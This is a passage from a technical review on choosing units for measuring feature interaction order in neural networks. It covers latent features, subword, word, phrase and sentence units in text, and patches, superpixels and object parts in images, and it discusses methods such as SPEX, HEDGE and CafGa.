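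The construction also works in reverse, replacing higher-order interactions with pairwise ones by adding variables. *Hierarchical Models as Marginals of Hierarchical Models* (2015) cites a theorem by Younes that a model of binary variables with M interactions of order three or more can be rewritten with only pairwise terms by adding M hidden binary units. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, replaces an interaction among p binary variables with a single extra variable linked pairwise to each of them. This works because the extra variable has 2ᵖ states, one for every combination of the originals. If its p components counted as separate variables, the interaction of order p would reappear among them.

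### The triviality objection

Order becomes meaningless if the choice of latent features is unrestricted. If h is the model itself, the only latent feature is the output, and every model is first-order, including one with random weights. Some set of latent features therefore makes any model low-order, so the existence of such a set alone doesn't distinguish one model from another.

Requiring h to keep all the information in the input doesn't help. For the product xy with y not zero, the pair (xy, y) determines x and y, and the output is the pair's first entry.

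Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related theorem about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst learns an invertible map from the network's activations to latent variables, swaps the value of a latent variable between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theorem says that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

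- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- no layer gives two inputs the same activations;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm can be laid out in order across the layers;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem concerns algorithms and not interaction order, but the same loophole applies to both. It shows that a suitable map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues partly addressed this question with experiments on Pythia language models. The models read sentences where one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. With flexible nonlinear maps, the models matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly, even when their weights were random. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close. The nonlinear maps also failed when the test sentences used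 names absent from the training sentences.

### Which restrictions help

The usual reply is to restrict h, for example by requiring the activation to be a weighted sum of fixed feature directions, as it is in a sparse autoencoder up to some error. This linear decoding rules out using the output as the only feature, because one number is not enough to reconstruct the activation. It also rules out the pair (xy, y), because x is not a weighted sum of xy and y, but it still allows every rotation.

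It also allows features that the model does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a network with one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that switches the verb between singular and plural. A linear map can link the two, so that swapping the subject's gender appears to control the verb's number. They prove that such a map exists if both directions exist and the inputs cluster tightly enough along the first one, and they find one in Pythia-1b. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a similar map to find two dimensions that seemed to hold the carried digit in two-digit sums, but removing those dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

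These maps were trained to produce the result the analyst was looking for. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is a safer source of units because its training doesn't use the output under study. But Sutter and colleagues suspect that it could also compress two such directions into one feature.

Sparsity, the requirement that few features be active on any input, is not a useful constraint by itself, because a single feature that copies the output is as sparse as possible. It becomes useful when combined with linear decoding, since rotating a sparse set of features usually makes nearly all of them active. Sparsity selects directions based on the distribution of activations, without using the curvature H, so sparse features are not guaranteed to interact weakly. It is therefore informative that the features Ma and colleagues tested had lower residuals than random rotations.

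An analyst should also use one dictionary for all inputs. Otherwise they could remove every pairwise interaction in a quadratic model by recomputing the eigenvectors of H for each input. Suppose the output is xy in some contexts and (x² − y²)/2 in others. Two contributions (a, b) and (p, q) do not interact in the first case if aq + bp = 0, and in the second if ap − bq = 0. Both equations hold only if one contribution is zero, so no pair of directions makes the model additive in both contexts. A larger dictionary could still contain x, y, s and d, with a different pair used in each context.

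A large enough dictionary can meet all three requirements just by memorising the training data. It gives each training input its own entry, pointing in the direction of that input's activation. Decoding is then linear, one feature is active at a time, the dictionary is the same for all inputs, and everything is first-order. A limit on the dictionary's size would rule this out, and so would a test on new inputs, like the one with new names.

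The remaining reply is to count the encoder's complexity. How much to count depends on the claim. If the claim is that the layers after a certain point combine their features additively, only the encoder that the analyst added matters. In a standard sparse autoencoder, this encoder is one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. If the claim is that the whole model has few interactions, the earlier layers are also part of h, and they may contain most of the interactions.

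There is no agreed way to trade encoder complexity against order. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recall a similar dispute over probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Researchers tried controlling for memorisation, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring minimum description length, but none of these settled the dispute. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends building each high-level variable from a separate set of low-level ones, penalising maps that assume away causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once, since tests of single variables miss interactions. It says these steps reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

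### Measures that a rotation cannot lower

Another option is to use a measure of order that rotations don't change, such as polynomial degree. Both xy and (s² − d²)/2 have degree two, because a square counts as two factors even though it involves only one feature.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a more elaborate measure from learning theory, called the leap of a function. It is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the function's terms are added one at a time, in the sequence that makes this number smallest. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has order four and leap four. The sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ also has order four, but its leap is one because each term adds only one new variable. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the leap determines how quickly training time grows with the number of inputs. They prove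 a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on a class of functions of Gaussian inputs.

For Gaussian inputs, a new variable that enters as a square counts twice, so the product xy has leap two before and after the rotation. The rotation does change the leap of other functions, such as x + y + xy, which has leap one in x and y. In the new variables it becomes √2·s + (s² − d²)/2, which has leap two because d appears only as a square. Abbe and colleagues therefore also define an isotropic leap, the largest value over all rotations. This describes a function in its least favourable coordinates, whereas an analyst choosing latent features is looking for favourable ones.

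The leap measures how hard a function is to learn, so it cannot replace the residual for a trained network. But an analyst can borrow the idea of counting squares by testing each feature at half strength as well as removing it. In the example with x = 3 and y = 1, adding s to the empty state raises the output by 4 at full strength but by only 1 at half strength. A linear response would give 2 at half strength.

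## Choosing units for text: subwords, words, phrases or sentences

An analyst can divide text into units without the training that latent features require. Writers already divide text into words and sentences, and a model's tokenizer splits some words into smaller pieces (subwords). The analyst can use any of these divisions or group words into phrases.

Calculating every interaction exactly takes far more computation when the units are smaller. One example is a puzzle from the SPEX experiments of Kang and colleagues, based on the trolley problem. In the usual problem, pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley that is about to hit five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and pulling the lever might cause physical strain because the reader hasn't stretched. The model has to answer true or false to the statement that one should not pull the lever, and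 the sensible answer is "true". The scenario has 47 words in three sentences, so there are 8 possible masks if the units are sentences and about 140 trillion if they are words. The analyst can calculate every interaction exactly with sentences, but with words has to estimate the interactions from a sample of masks or, as some studies do, analyse only ten or so of the words.

### Subwords or words

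Subwords are the pieces the model processes, and an analyst who uses them does not have to decide where each unit ends. However, two models may split the same word differently, so interaction orders counted in subwords are not comparable between them.

One might expect the pieces of a word to interact strongly, since they mean little alone. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, found the opposite. They studied adjacent tokens in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked tokens, on English, German and Turkish text. For each pair of tokens a and b, they measured the size of

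output(full text) − output(a masked) − output(b masked) + output(both masked)

and divided it by the size of the full output. Each output is a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, so the result has a size but no sign. All other tokens stay in place, which means that the difference equals the sum of the interactions I(S) over every set S that contains both a and b. The measure can detect that two tokens interact, but not how many others take part.

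In all three languages, tokens from the same word interacted less than adjacent tokens in general. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the model can guess a missing subword from the rest of the word, so masking it removes little information. As evidence, they found that interactions are stronger where the model has more trouble predicting the token, and that this link is tighter within words. The explanation is incomplete, because if either half of a word is enough to guess the other, masking both should do damage that masking one does not, which is itself an interaction. For the interaction to be weak, the model must also be able to do without both halves, perhaps because the word has a third piece or the rest of the sentence makes the word obvious.

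Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, directly compared words and subwords as units for attribution. The audit studied language models that return a probability for each of a few given options instead of writing text, and the comparison used 100 inputs to the smallest, Tev1-0.8B. Some inputs were pairs of sentences where the model judged whether one follows from the other, and the rest were artificial notes about emergency patients. Four attribution methods scored the words of each input and then its subwords. Delaunay deleted the highest-scoring units and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell, averaged over deleting the top 1% to 50% of units.

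The average fall was between 0.38 and 0.67, and switching from words to subwords changed it by at most 0.02. Deleting units in random order caused a larger fall with subwords than with words, so the attribution methods beat random order by a wider margin with words in all 16 comparisons. How a unit was removed mattered more than its size. Replacing words with "[MASK]" instead of deleting them reduced the fall by 0.03 to 0.10.

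This evidence is about scores for single units rather than interaction order, but it suggests that an analyst loses little by using words, which are fewer and easier to interpret.

Delaunay also tested words in a setting with a known answer, by putting a rule in the question, such as classifying a harmless note as an emergency only if two code words both appeared. In 26 tests where the models followed such a rule, a pairwise interaction score always identified the two words and the sign of their interaction. When the rule instead required any one of three code words, scores based on probabilities recovered the full pattern in only 57% of 28 tests, compared with 89% for scores based on log-odds. One code word already brings the probability close to 1, so adding another can barely raise it. Words were the right units in both cases, so the failures came from the value function.

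### Phrases

Idioms are the strongest case for using phrases as units, because their meaning does not follow from their words. Singhvi and colleagues applied the same measure to Wikipedia text. They used an automatic tagger to find multiword expressions, such as "break a leg", and compared pairs of tokens inside them with pairs in general. They tested BERT, which predicts a token from the text on both sides of it, and GPT-2, which uses only the text before it.

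In both models, interactions are weaker when the two tokens are further apart or further from the predicted token, so the comparison holds both distances fixed. In BERT, pairs inside an expression interacted more strongly than average at every distance, most clearly when the predicted token was close. In GPT-2, they did so only at larger distances.

Singhvi and colleagues attribute the contrast with subwords to predictability. A multiword expression is often a string of common words that take on a new meaning together, so the rest of the expression does not make up for a missing word. This is plausible, but the two experiments used different models, which could also explain the contrast. The measure also covers only two tokens at a time, so it cannot distinguish a third-order interaction in "break a leg" from three separate pairwise interactions.

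An analyst could instead use phrases from a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. This suits BERT better than GPT-2. In BERT, tokens that are closer in the grammatical structure tend to interact more strongly, even at the same distance in the text. This tendency is much weaker in GPT-2. Most current language models predict text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, but they may behave differently because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019.

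A phrase unit works in one case from the trolley puzzle but not in another. Llama 3.2 3B answered the puzzle correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. With words as units, SPEX found a third-order interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". These words are adjacent, so merging them into one phrase makes the interaction part of a first-order effect.

Kang and colleagues also found that many words in the last sentence, about stretching, had negative effects of their own. Removing the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which confirms that the sentence misleads the model but doesn't test the three-word interaction separately.

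GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time, and for a different reason. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words are central to the original trolley problem, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. One prompt is weak evidence of overfitting, but it does show a limit of phrase units. The two uses of "trolley" are in the first and second sentences, and "pulling" is in the third. Any stretch of text containing all four words covers at least 33 of the prompt's 47 words, so no ordinary phrase can contain them all. Merging "pulling the lever" into one unit lowers the order to three at best. Using whole sentences as units also leaves it at three, the highest order possible with three sentences.

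Units do not have to be contiguous, since the merging rule works for any grouping. Both uses of "trolley" refer to the same object, so an analyst could reasonably mask them together, which also lowers the order to three. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2023 method that can group distant words. However, "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" form an obvious group only after the search has found their interaction.

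Long-range interactions are likely wherever a model has to compare two parts of its input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a name in the claim matters because it also occurs in the evidence. With phrase units, this remains an interaction between two units. For most purposes that is the right description, because the analyst wants to find the match between claim and evidence.

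### Building phrases from measured interactions

Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to derive phrases from the model's behaviour instead of from grammar. At the time, the usual test models were BERT and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (Singh et al., 2019) starts with single words and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces into larger ones. To score a phrase, it splits each of the network's internal activations into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that involves the rest of the sentence, and carries both parts through the layers. The β part of the output is the phrase's score. Two phrases interact if their joint score differs from the sum of their separate scores.

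Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that β does not come from the phrase alone. A linear layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant b, the bias. The method divides the bias between the two parts in proportion to their size:

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).

Suppose Wβ and b both equal 1. If the rest of the sentence also contributes 1, the phrase scores 1.5, but if the rest contributes 3, the phrase scores 1.25. A phrase's score therefore changes with the words around it. This undermines the interaction score, because subtracting the separate scores of two phrases isolates their joint effect only if neither score depends on the other phrase.

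Jin and colleagues proposed to average the context out. One of their methods uses a language model to replace ten words near the phrase with 20 different samples. It measures the effect of masking the phrase in each version and takes the mean. They compared the scores with people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was:

| Scoring method | Correlation with ratings, BERT | Correlation with ratings, LSTM |
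|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Additive word scores (GradSHAP) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Masking with sampled contexts | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The new method did much better than the old one but only a little better than additive scores, so most of the agreement with the ratings did not require interactions. The phrases came from existing parse trees, so the test evaluated only the scores, not the choice of phrases. Jin and colleagues still used bottom-up joining. They combined it with another of their scores in a model that identifies relations between people, and it picked out the words "a sister" next to a person's name as a sign that two people are siblings. The original contextual decomposition scores failed on that example.

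*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, a top-down method that starts with the whole text as one unit. For every possible cut, HEDGE estimates the interaction between the two sides, averaged over masks of the neighbouring pieces. It then cuts where the interaction is weakest and repeats until only single words remain. This produces a tree of phrases, and the analyst can take units from any level.

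The published formula selects the lowest interaction value rather than the one closest to zero, so it treats a strong negative interaction as very weak. Two words of praise that are each enough for a positive prediction interact negatively, so the formula tends to separate them early. A pair like "never fails", whose interaction supports a positive prediction, stays together longer.

Chen and colleagues also tried joining pieces from the bottom up with the same interaction measure, and found that this worked less well than splitting the text from the top down. They argue that there are more pieces at the bottom, so the estimates are less accurate, and an early mistake affects every later step. They give one example, the sentence "a waste of good performance". The top-down version found the phrase "waste of good" while splitting the sentence, but the bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good"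 only at the last step.

One test compared HEDGE with an older method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, by taking the most important phrase that each method found in a review and scattering its words across the sentence. For an LSTM, the probability of the original prediction fell by 0.020 with HEDGE and 0.015 with the older method on short reviews, and by 0.050 and 0.038 on long ones. These differences are small. Scattering the words also breaks the grammar of the sentence, so the test does not isolate interactions.

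In a second test, people saw only the top phrase or word for each of 100 reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. Their guesses matched it 89% of the time with HEDGE, 68% with the older method, and 85% with LIME, which fits an additive model to single words. Phrases therefore helped people only slightly more than good single words did.

Units built this way are specific to one model. In a positive review containing "never fails", HEDGE found an interaction between the two words in BERT, which classified the review correctly, but not in an LSTM, which misclassified it. An analyst who gives each model its own phrases cannot use interaction order to compare the models. Merging the words that interact most strongly also risks circularity, because the merging itself removes their interactions from the results. HEDGE only produces contiguous phrases, so it could not have isolated the four words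 that interact in GPT-4o mini.

### Sentences

For long documents, sentences are a practical unit. There are few of them, a reader can judge what each one contributes, and removing one leaves the others grammatical. But they may not contribute separately, even if most interactions among words stay within a sentence. In the SPEX results given earlier, short inputs had higher residuals with sentences than with words.

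Kang and colleagues also tested longer inputs and a third task. They report R², the share of variance explained, for several kinds of model. LIME is additive, Faith-Banzhaf fits the best model with interactions up to a chosen order, and SPEX's settings limit it to roughly order five. The researchers used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for the other two tasks, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage.

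| Task and units | Number of units | LIME | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, words | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | | | 0.93 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | | | 0.57 |

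One reason an additive model over sentences fits poorly is that answering a HotpotQA question usually requires combining sentences. Kang and colleagues note that every question can be answered from at most three sentences. If the output were an AND of three sentences, an additive model would explain 3/7 of the variance (43%), and a model that also included pairs would explain 6/7 (86%). The measured additive fit is close to this, at 38%, but adding pairs raises it to only 63%. Llama's output therefore depends on more complicated combinations of sentences than a person needs to answer the question.

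The longer inputs show how much the task and the model matter. With Llama on inputs of 32 to 63 units, an additive model explains 44% with sentences on HotpotQA and 29% with words on DROP, so the coarser unit now looks more additive. But the additive model explains 67% for DistilBERT on film reviews, which are also divided into words. None of these comparisons changes only the units. Isolating their effect would require running one model on the same questions, masking words in one run and sentences in another.

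In these results, sparse interactions are not always low order. SPEX used an average of 370 coefficients for the short film reviews but only 108 for the short HotpotQA inputs, where the units were sentences and more of the variance lay at high order. Some of this difference may come from coefficients that SPEX missed, since its fit on HotpotQA is less complete.

HotpotQA also allows a comparison with human judgement, because annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, a similar index based on Shapley values, for every number of masks they tried. An interaction consisting of a single marked sentence gets full credit, so a high score doesn't prove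 that a method found all the marked sentences.

A more convincing example is a long input with 128 sentences, which has 341,376 possible triples. The strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that the annotators had marked. Here a third-order interaction is useful because it shows which sentences the model combined as evidence. Merging the three sentences into one unit would hide this.

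### Units of different sizes in one text

An analyst can use units of different sizes in the same text. CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users group words by hand and then calculates a Shapley value for each group. In their example, GPT-4o mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat, when the restaurant serves only steak tartare. With sentences as units, the two sentences containing the relevant facts scored highest, but the user could not tell which facts in them mattered. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" into their own groups, and these received high scores.

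The tool also calculates a rating of how well the scores predict the effect of removing and restoring text, which rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This rating favors smaller units because it depends on how few words it takes to change the prediction, and a short phrase can contain the decisive fact without the rest of its sentence.

Boyle and colleagues then asked ten people to create explanations with CafGa for several kinds of task. Four machine-learning experts compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful one in each set. They preferred the explanations with hand-made groups in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The preference for hand-made groups was strongest, at 75%, for HotpotQA, where a sentence often contains several facts.

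The study is small, and the experts judged helpfulness, not interaction order. It supports using hand-made phrases to explain a single decision to a person. Their disadvantage for measuring order across many inputs is that two people may group the same text differently.

MExGen automates part of the process by working from coarse to fine. According to Boyle and colleagues, it first scores large units such as paragraphs, then divides only the highest-scoring one. This saves many model runs but can miss important text in the other units. If praise and criticism cancel within a sentence, as they did for "brilliant" and "dull", the method would leave that sentence undivided even though it contains some of the most influential words in the text. Analysts can help find such cases by also dividing a few randomly chosen low-scoring sentences and checking whether any of their words have large effects.

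## Choosing units for images: pixels, patches, superpixels or object parts

Text comes divided into words and sentences, but an image has no ready-made units between the pixel and the whole picture. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, which is too many to search, and one pixel rarely means anything alone. Analysts therefore group pixels with a regular grid, a segmentation algorithm or hand-drawn outlines. Some instead mask blocks of an early feature map, or analyse only a few selected patches.

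### What each unit hides

| Unit | How the analyst gets it | Typical number per image | Interactions hidden inside a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Comes with the image | 784 for a small digit, about 50,000 for a photograph | None |
| Grid cell (patch) | Cut the image into equal rectangles | 48 to about 1,000 | Those among neighbouring pixels, whatever they show |
| Superpixel | Cluster pixels by colour and position | 50 to 1,250 | Those within an area of similar colour |
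| Segmented object | Run a segmentation network | A handful | All those among the object's parts |
| Hand-annotated part | Draw outlines by hand | 8 to 10 | Those within one part |

Any unit larger than a pixel is likely to hide strong interactions between the pixels inside it. Singhvi and colleagues applied their pairwise measure to pixels in two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, and found that interactions weakened with distance. Interactions between neighbouring pixels were strongest deep inside an object and weakest near its outline. Pixels at the edge interacted more with nearby pixels of the object than with nearby background. A unit that follows the outline can therefore keep interacting pixels together, whereas a grid line through the object separates some of them.

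A grid lets the analyst divide an image without deciding what it contains. It also suits vision transformers, which split the image into square patches and process each patch as a token. But patch size differs between models, so interaction orders counted in patches are no more comparable across models than those counted in subwords.

The main drawback of a grid is that its cell boundaries don't follow the image content. *Dynamic Granularity Matters* (2025) compares patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide and finds that large ones tend to mix texture, edges and background, while small ones often contain a single material, such as fur. A cell that is half dog and half floor may combine effects of opposite sign, as merging "brilliant" and "dull" did, which can raise the residual.

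Superpixels reduce this problem. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC, a widely used superpixel algorithm. SLIC represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and spreads a chosen number of cluster centres evenly over the image. Each pixel joins a nearby centre with a similar colour, each centre moves to the average of its pixels, and the two steps repeat until the clusters settle. SLIC does not use the model under study, and it can group a brown dog with a brown floor.

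*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) assumes that all pixels in a superpixel have the same effect on the prediction. Masking a superpixel as one unit does not require this assumption, because the superpixel's effect is the sum of all the interactions inside it, whether or not they are equal. The assumption matters only if the analyst spreads the superpixel's score over its pixels.

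Segmentation networks such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outline whole objects, which leaves few units and hides interactions among an object's parts. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, consider even patches and superpixels too coarse. Their method works with pixels and uses SAM's outlines only to keep groups of pixels compact. Within an outline, it starts from the pixel that an attribution method ranks highest. It then adds pixels whose second derivative with the first pixel exceeds a threshold, until the group reaches a maximum size that the analyst sets.

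The size of such a group can exceed the order of any interaction within it. Mehrotra and colleagues reason that a higher-order interaction implies interactions among its subsets, but interactions among subsets do not imply a higher-order one. If the output is quadratic in the pixels and one pixel interacts with a hundred others, the method can put all of them in one group, although no interaction has an order above two.

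Hand-annotated parts match across images, so an analyst can check whether the same interaction recurs. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, outlined nine parts, such as the left eye, the nose and the hair, in each of 50 faces, and eight parts in each of 20 birds. They kept the number of parts small to limit the computation needed to calculate every interaction.

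Li and Zhang's parts cover only the foreground, and they average each interaction over versions of the image in which the background ranges from fully masked to fully visible. Their method therefore cannot show an interaction between a bird and the water behind it, even if the network depends on that interaction. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case, in which the network recognises a duck from the bird and the ocean together. An analyst who uses annotated parts can measure such interactions by making the background a unit too.

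### A dog with a basketball

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a photograph of a dog with a basketball. They asked LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a language model that accepts images, what the photograph showed, and it answered "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into a 6-by-8 grid, which allows about 280 trillion masks, and blurred the masked cells. The value function was the log probability of the original answer.

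SPEX found positive interactions between cells showing the dog and cells showing the ball. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises both objects and understands that the dog is playing with the ball.

The log scale makes this evidence stronger than plain probabilities would. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If showing the dog only made "dog" more likely and showing the ball only made "basketball" more likely, the two effects would add, with no interaction. With plain probabilities they would multiply, and an interaction would appear even though the model had recognised the objects separately. But the model might describe any dog near a ball as playing with it, so one photograph cannot establish that the model recognises the activity.

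SPEX also found negative interactions between different parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues interpret these as redundancy, since a second part adds little once the model has the first. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) similarly explains that, in object detectors, two patches with nearly the same information contribute about as much together as either does alone, so their interaction is negative.

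The merging rule predicts which interactions remain if the dog and the ball each become one unit. Suppose cells d₁ and d₂ both show the dog, either one is enough to recognise it, and cell b shows the ball. Recognising the dog adds 2 to the score, recognising the ball adds 1, and recognising both adds another 3.

| Sets of cells | Their interactions | After merging | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
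| d₁; d₂; d₁ and d₂ | 2; 2; −2 | Dog | 2 |
| b | 1 | Ball | 1 |
| d₁ and b; d₂ and b; all three | 3; 3; −3 | Dog and ball | 3 |

The redundancy becomes part of the dog's first-order effect, so the highest order falls from three to two and the residual above order one falls from 0.22 to 0.11. The interaction between dog and ball remains, as it should, because it joins two different objects. Its size is 3, whereas adding up only the pairs of dog and ball cells would give 6, because that counts the dog twice. The third-order interaction among the cells corrects for this.

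In the real photograph, merging the dog's cells into one unit and the ball's into another would likewise make all interactions among dog cells part of one effect. All interactions that involve both dog and ball cells, and no others, would become part of one pairwise interaction. If the remaining cells become a single background unit, there are only three units, so no interaction can have an order above three. The analyst could no longer tell which part of the dog the model relies on.

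This prediction requires each cell to belong to one object, but in a grid of 48 cells some are likely to cross an outline. It also requires the blurred pixels to be the same whether the analyst masks one cell or the whole dog. They are the same if they all come from one blurred copy of the photograph, but not if the analyst blurs each masked region separately.

### Many patches of sky

The sky rule that Ren and colleagues discuss, in which one visible blue patch is enough, is an extreme case of the same redundancy. The first visible patch raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so the pair has an interaction of −1, which cancels the second patch's own effect of 1. With three patches, the single effects and the pair interactions add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so the triple must have an interaction of +1 to keep the output at 1. The interactions keep alternating between −1 and +1 up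 to the full set, so none is zero.

Merging the whole sky into one unit leaves a single first-order effect, but a superpixel algorithm may split the sky into several regions. With three regions, seven interactions remain, and the highest order is three. The highest order then depends on how finely the algorithm divides the sky, even though the division makes no difference to the network.

Ren and colleagues also describe a way to simplify the rule without changing the units. They fit OR interactions alongside the usual AND interactions. The sky then needs only one interaction, but it has order ten. The description becomes sparse but not low-order, whereas merging the units makes it both.

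OR interactions also give the analyst more freedom, who can split the same scores between AND and OR interactions in many ways. Ren and colleagues choose the split with the smallest total strength, so the resulting sparsity comes partly from the fitting procedure.

Random masks rarely reveal this kind of rule, just as they rarely reveal an AND of many units. Only one random mask in 1,024 hides all ten patches, so an analyst who ran 10,000 masks would see the whole sky hidden about ten times and could easily conclude that the network ignores it. Masking the sky as a single unit would reveal its effect in one comparison.

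### Changing the size of image regions

Few published studies change the size of image units and report what happens to the interactions. Ren and colleagues ran the most direct test, using networks that distinguish the digit three from other digits. They started with regions of 3 by 3 pixels at key points of the digit, then enlarged them to 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. At every size, a few interactions were strong and most were close to zero. They conclude that region size does not affect this sparsity.

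We can infer little about order from this result, because the analysts enlarged the regions without merging them. Each image kept roughly eight to ten units, so the highest possible order stayed the same. The merging rule also does not apply, because each enlarged region includes pixels that previously belonged to no unit. Nine regions of 3 by 3 pixels cover 81 of the image's 784 pixels, while nine regions of 7 by 7 cover up to 441.

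The published curves also leave out the order of each interaction. They show interaction strengths sorted from strongest to weakest and divided by the largest. A network with one strong first-order effect would produce the same curve as a network with one strong interaction among eight regions. Interactions could therefore have shifted from low to high order, or the other way, without visibly changing the curves.

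In a second comparison, Li and Zhang replaced the annotated face parts with SLIC superpixels and again found sparse interactions in networks that detect glasses. This changes how the image is divided, but the results again concern sparsity rather than interaction order.

In one of their examples, a strong interaction joined the superpixels around the two eyes. The network has to detect glasses, which extend across both eyes, so the superpixels split them into pieces. If the glasses were one unit, this interaction might well become part of a first-order effect. The annotated parts have the same problem, since they include the left eye and the right eye but not the glasses.

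A third comparison changes both the patch size and the model. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. One version uses patches 32 pixels wide and the other 16, which divides an image 224 pixels wide into 49 or 196 patches. Any difference in the results could come from the networks rather than the patch size. The explanations also cover interactions only up to pairs, so they cannot show a change in the highest order.

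Measuring only pairs is also more restrictive with small patches. Suppose each large patch covers four small ones and a single network could use both grids. The interaction between two large patches would then be the sum of 225 interactions among the eight small ones, only 16 of which are pairs. Even measuring pairs takes a lot of computation at this scale. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens give 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the 72 image and text tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs.

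A better test would keep the network and images fixed and measure the residual with units of several sizes, with the larger units made by merging smaller ones. Suitable units exist, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) remarks that few people still work on superpixels. *H-SPAM* (2026) introduces an algorithm that produces nested superpixels, for example 1,250, 500, 150 and 50 per image. Each large superpixel is a union of smaller ones, so the merging rule connects the levels. A grid with the same number of cells could serve as a comparison.

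### When "order" counts the surrounding patches

Another line of vision research reports that networks encode few "middle-order" interactions. This sounds as if they rarely combine a middling number of patches, but here "order" has a different meaning. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, always measure the interaction between two patches, i and j, while a set S of other patches is visible:

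Δ(i, j, S) = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S).

They average this difference over all sets S of m patches and call m the order. The network receives only the two patches at order zero and the whole image at the highest order. The number of interacting patches is always two, so "context size" would be a clearer name for m.

Deng and colleagues measure interaction strength by averaging the absolute value of the result over pairs and images. The strength follows a U-shaped curve, high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the patches are visible and low when about half are. They call this pattern the interaction bottleneck. It appears in convolutional networks, vision transformers, and models for text, tables and 3D shapes. In the training runs they tracked, it was present by the tenth pass through the data.

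This curve does not measure the size of the interactions I(R) defined earlier, because Δ(i, j, S) is the sum of I(R) over every set R that contains i and j and whose other members are all in S. If a network has only second-order interactions, Δ(i, j, S) does not depend on the context S, so the curve is flat.

An AND of ten patches in an image of 20 is a middle-sized interaction. Any two of the ten patches interact only when the other eight are visible. This is always the case when all 18 other patches are visible, but when only nine are, it happens in just 10 of the 48,620 possible contexts. The middle-sized interaction therefore registers almost entirely as "high-order".

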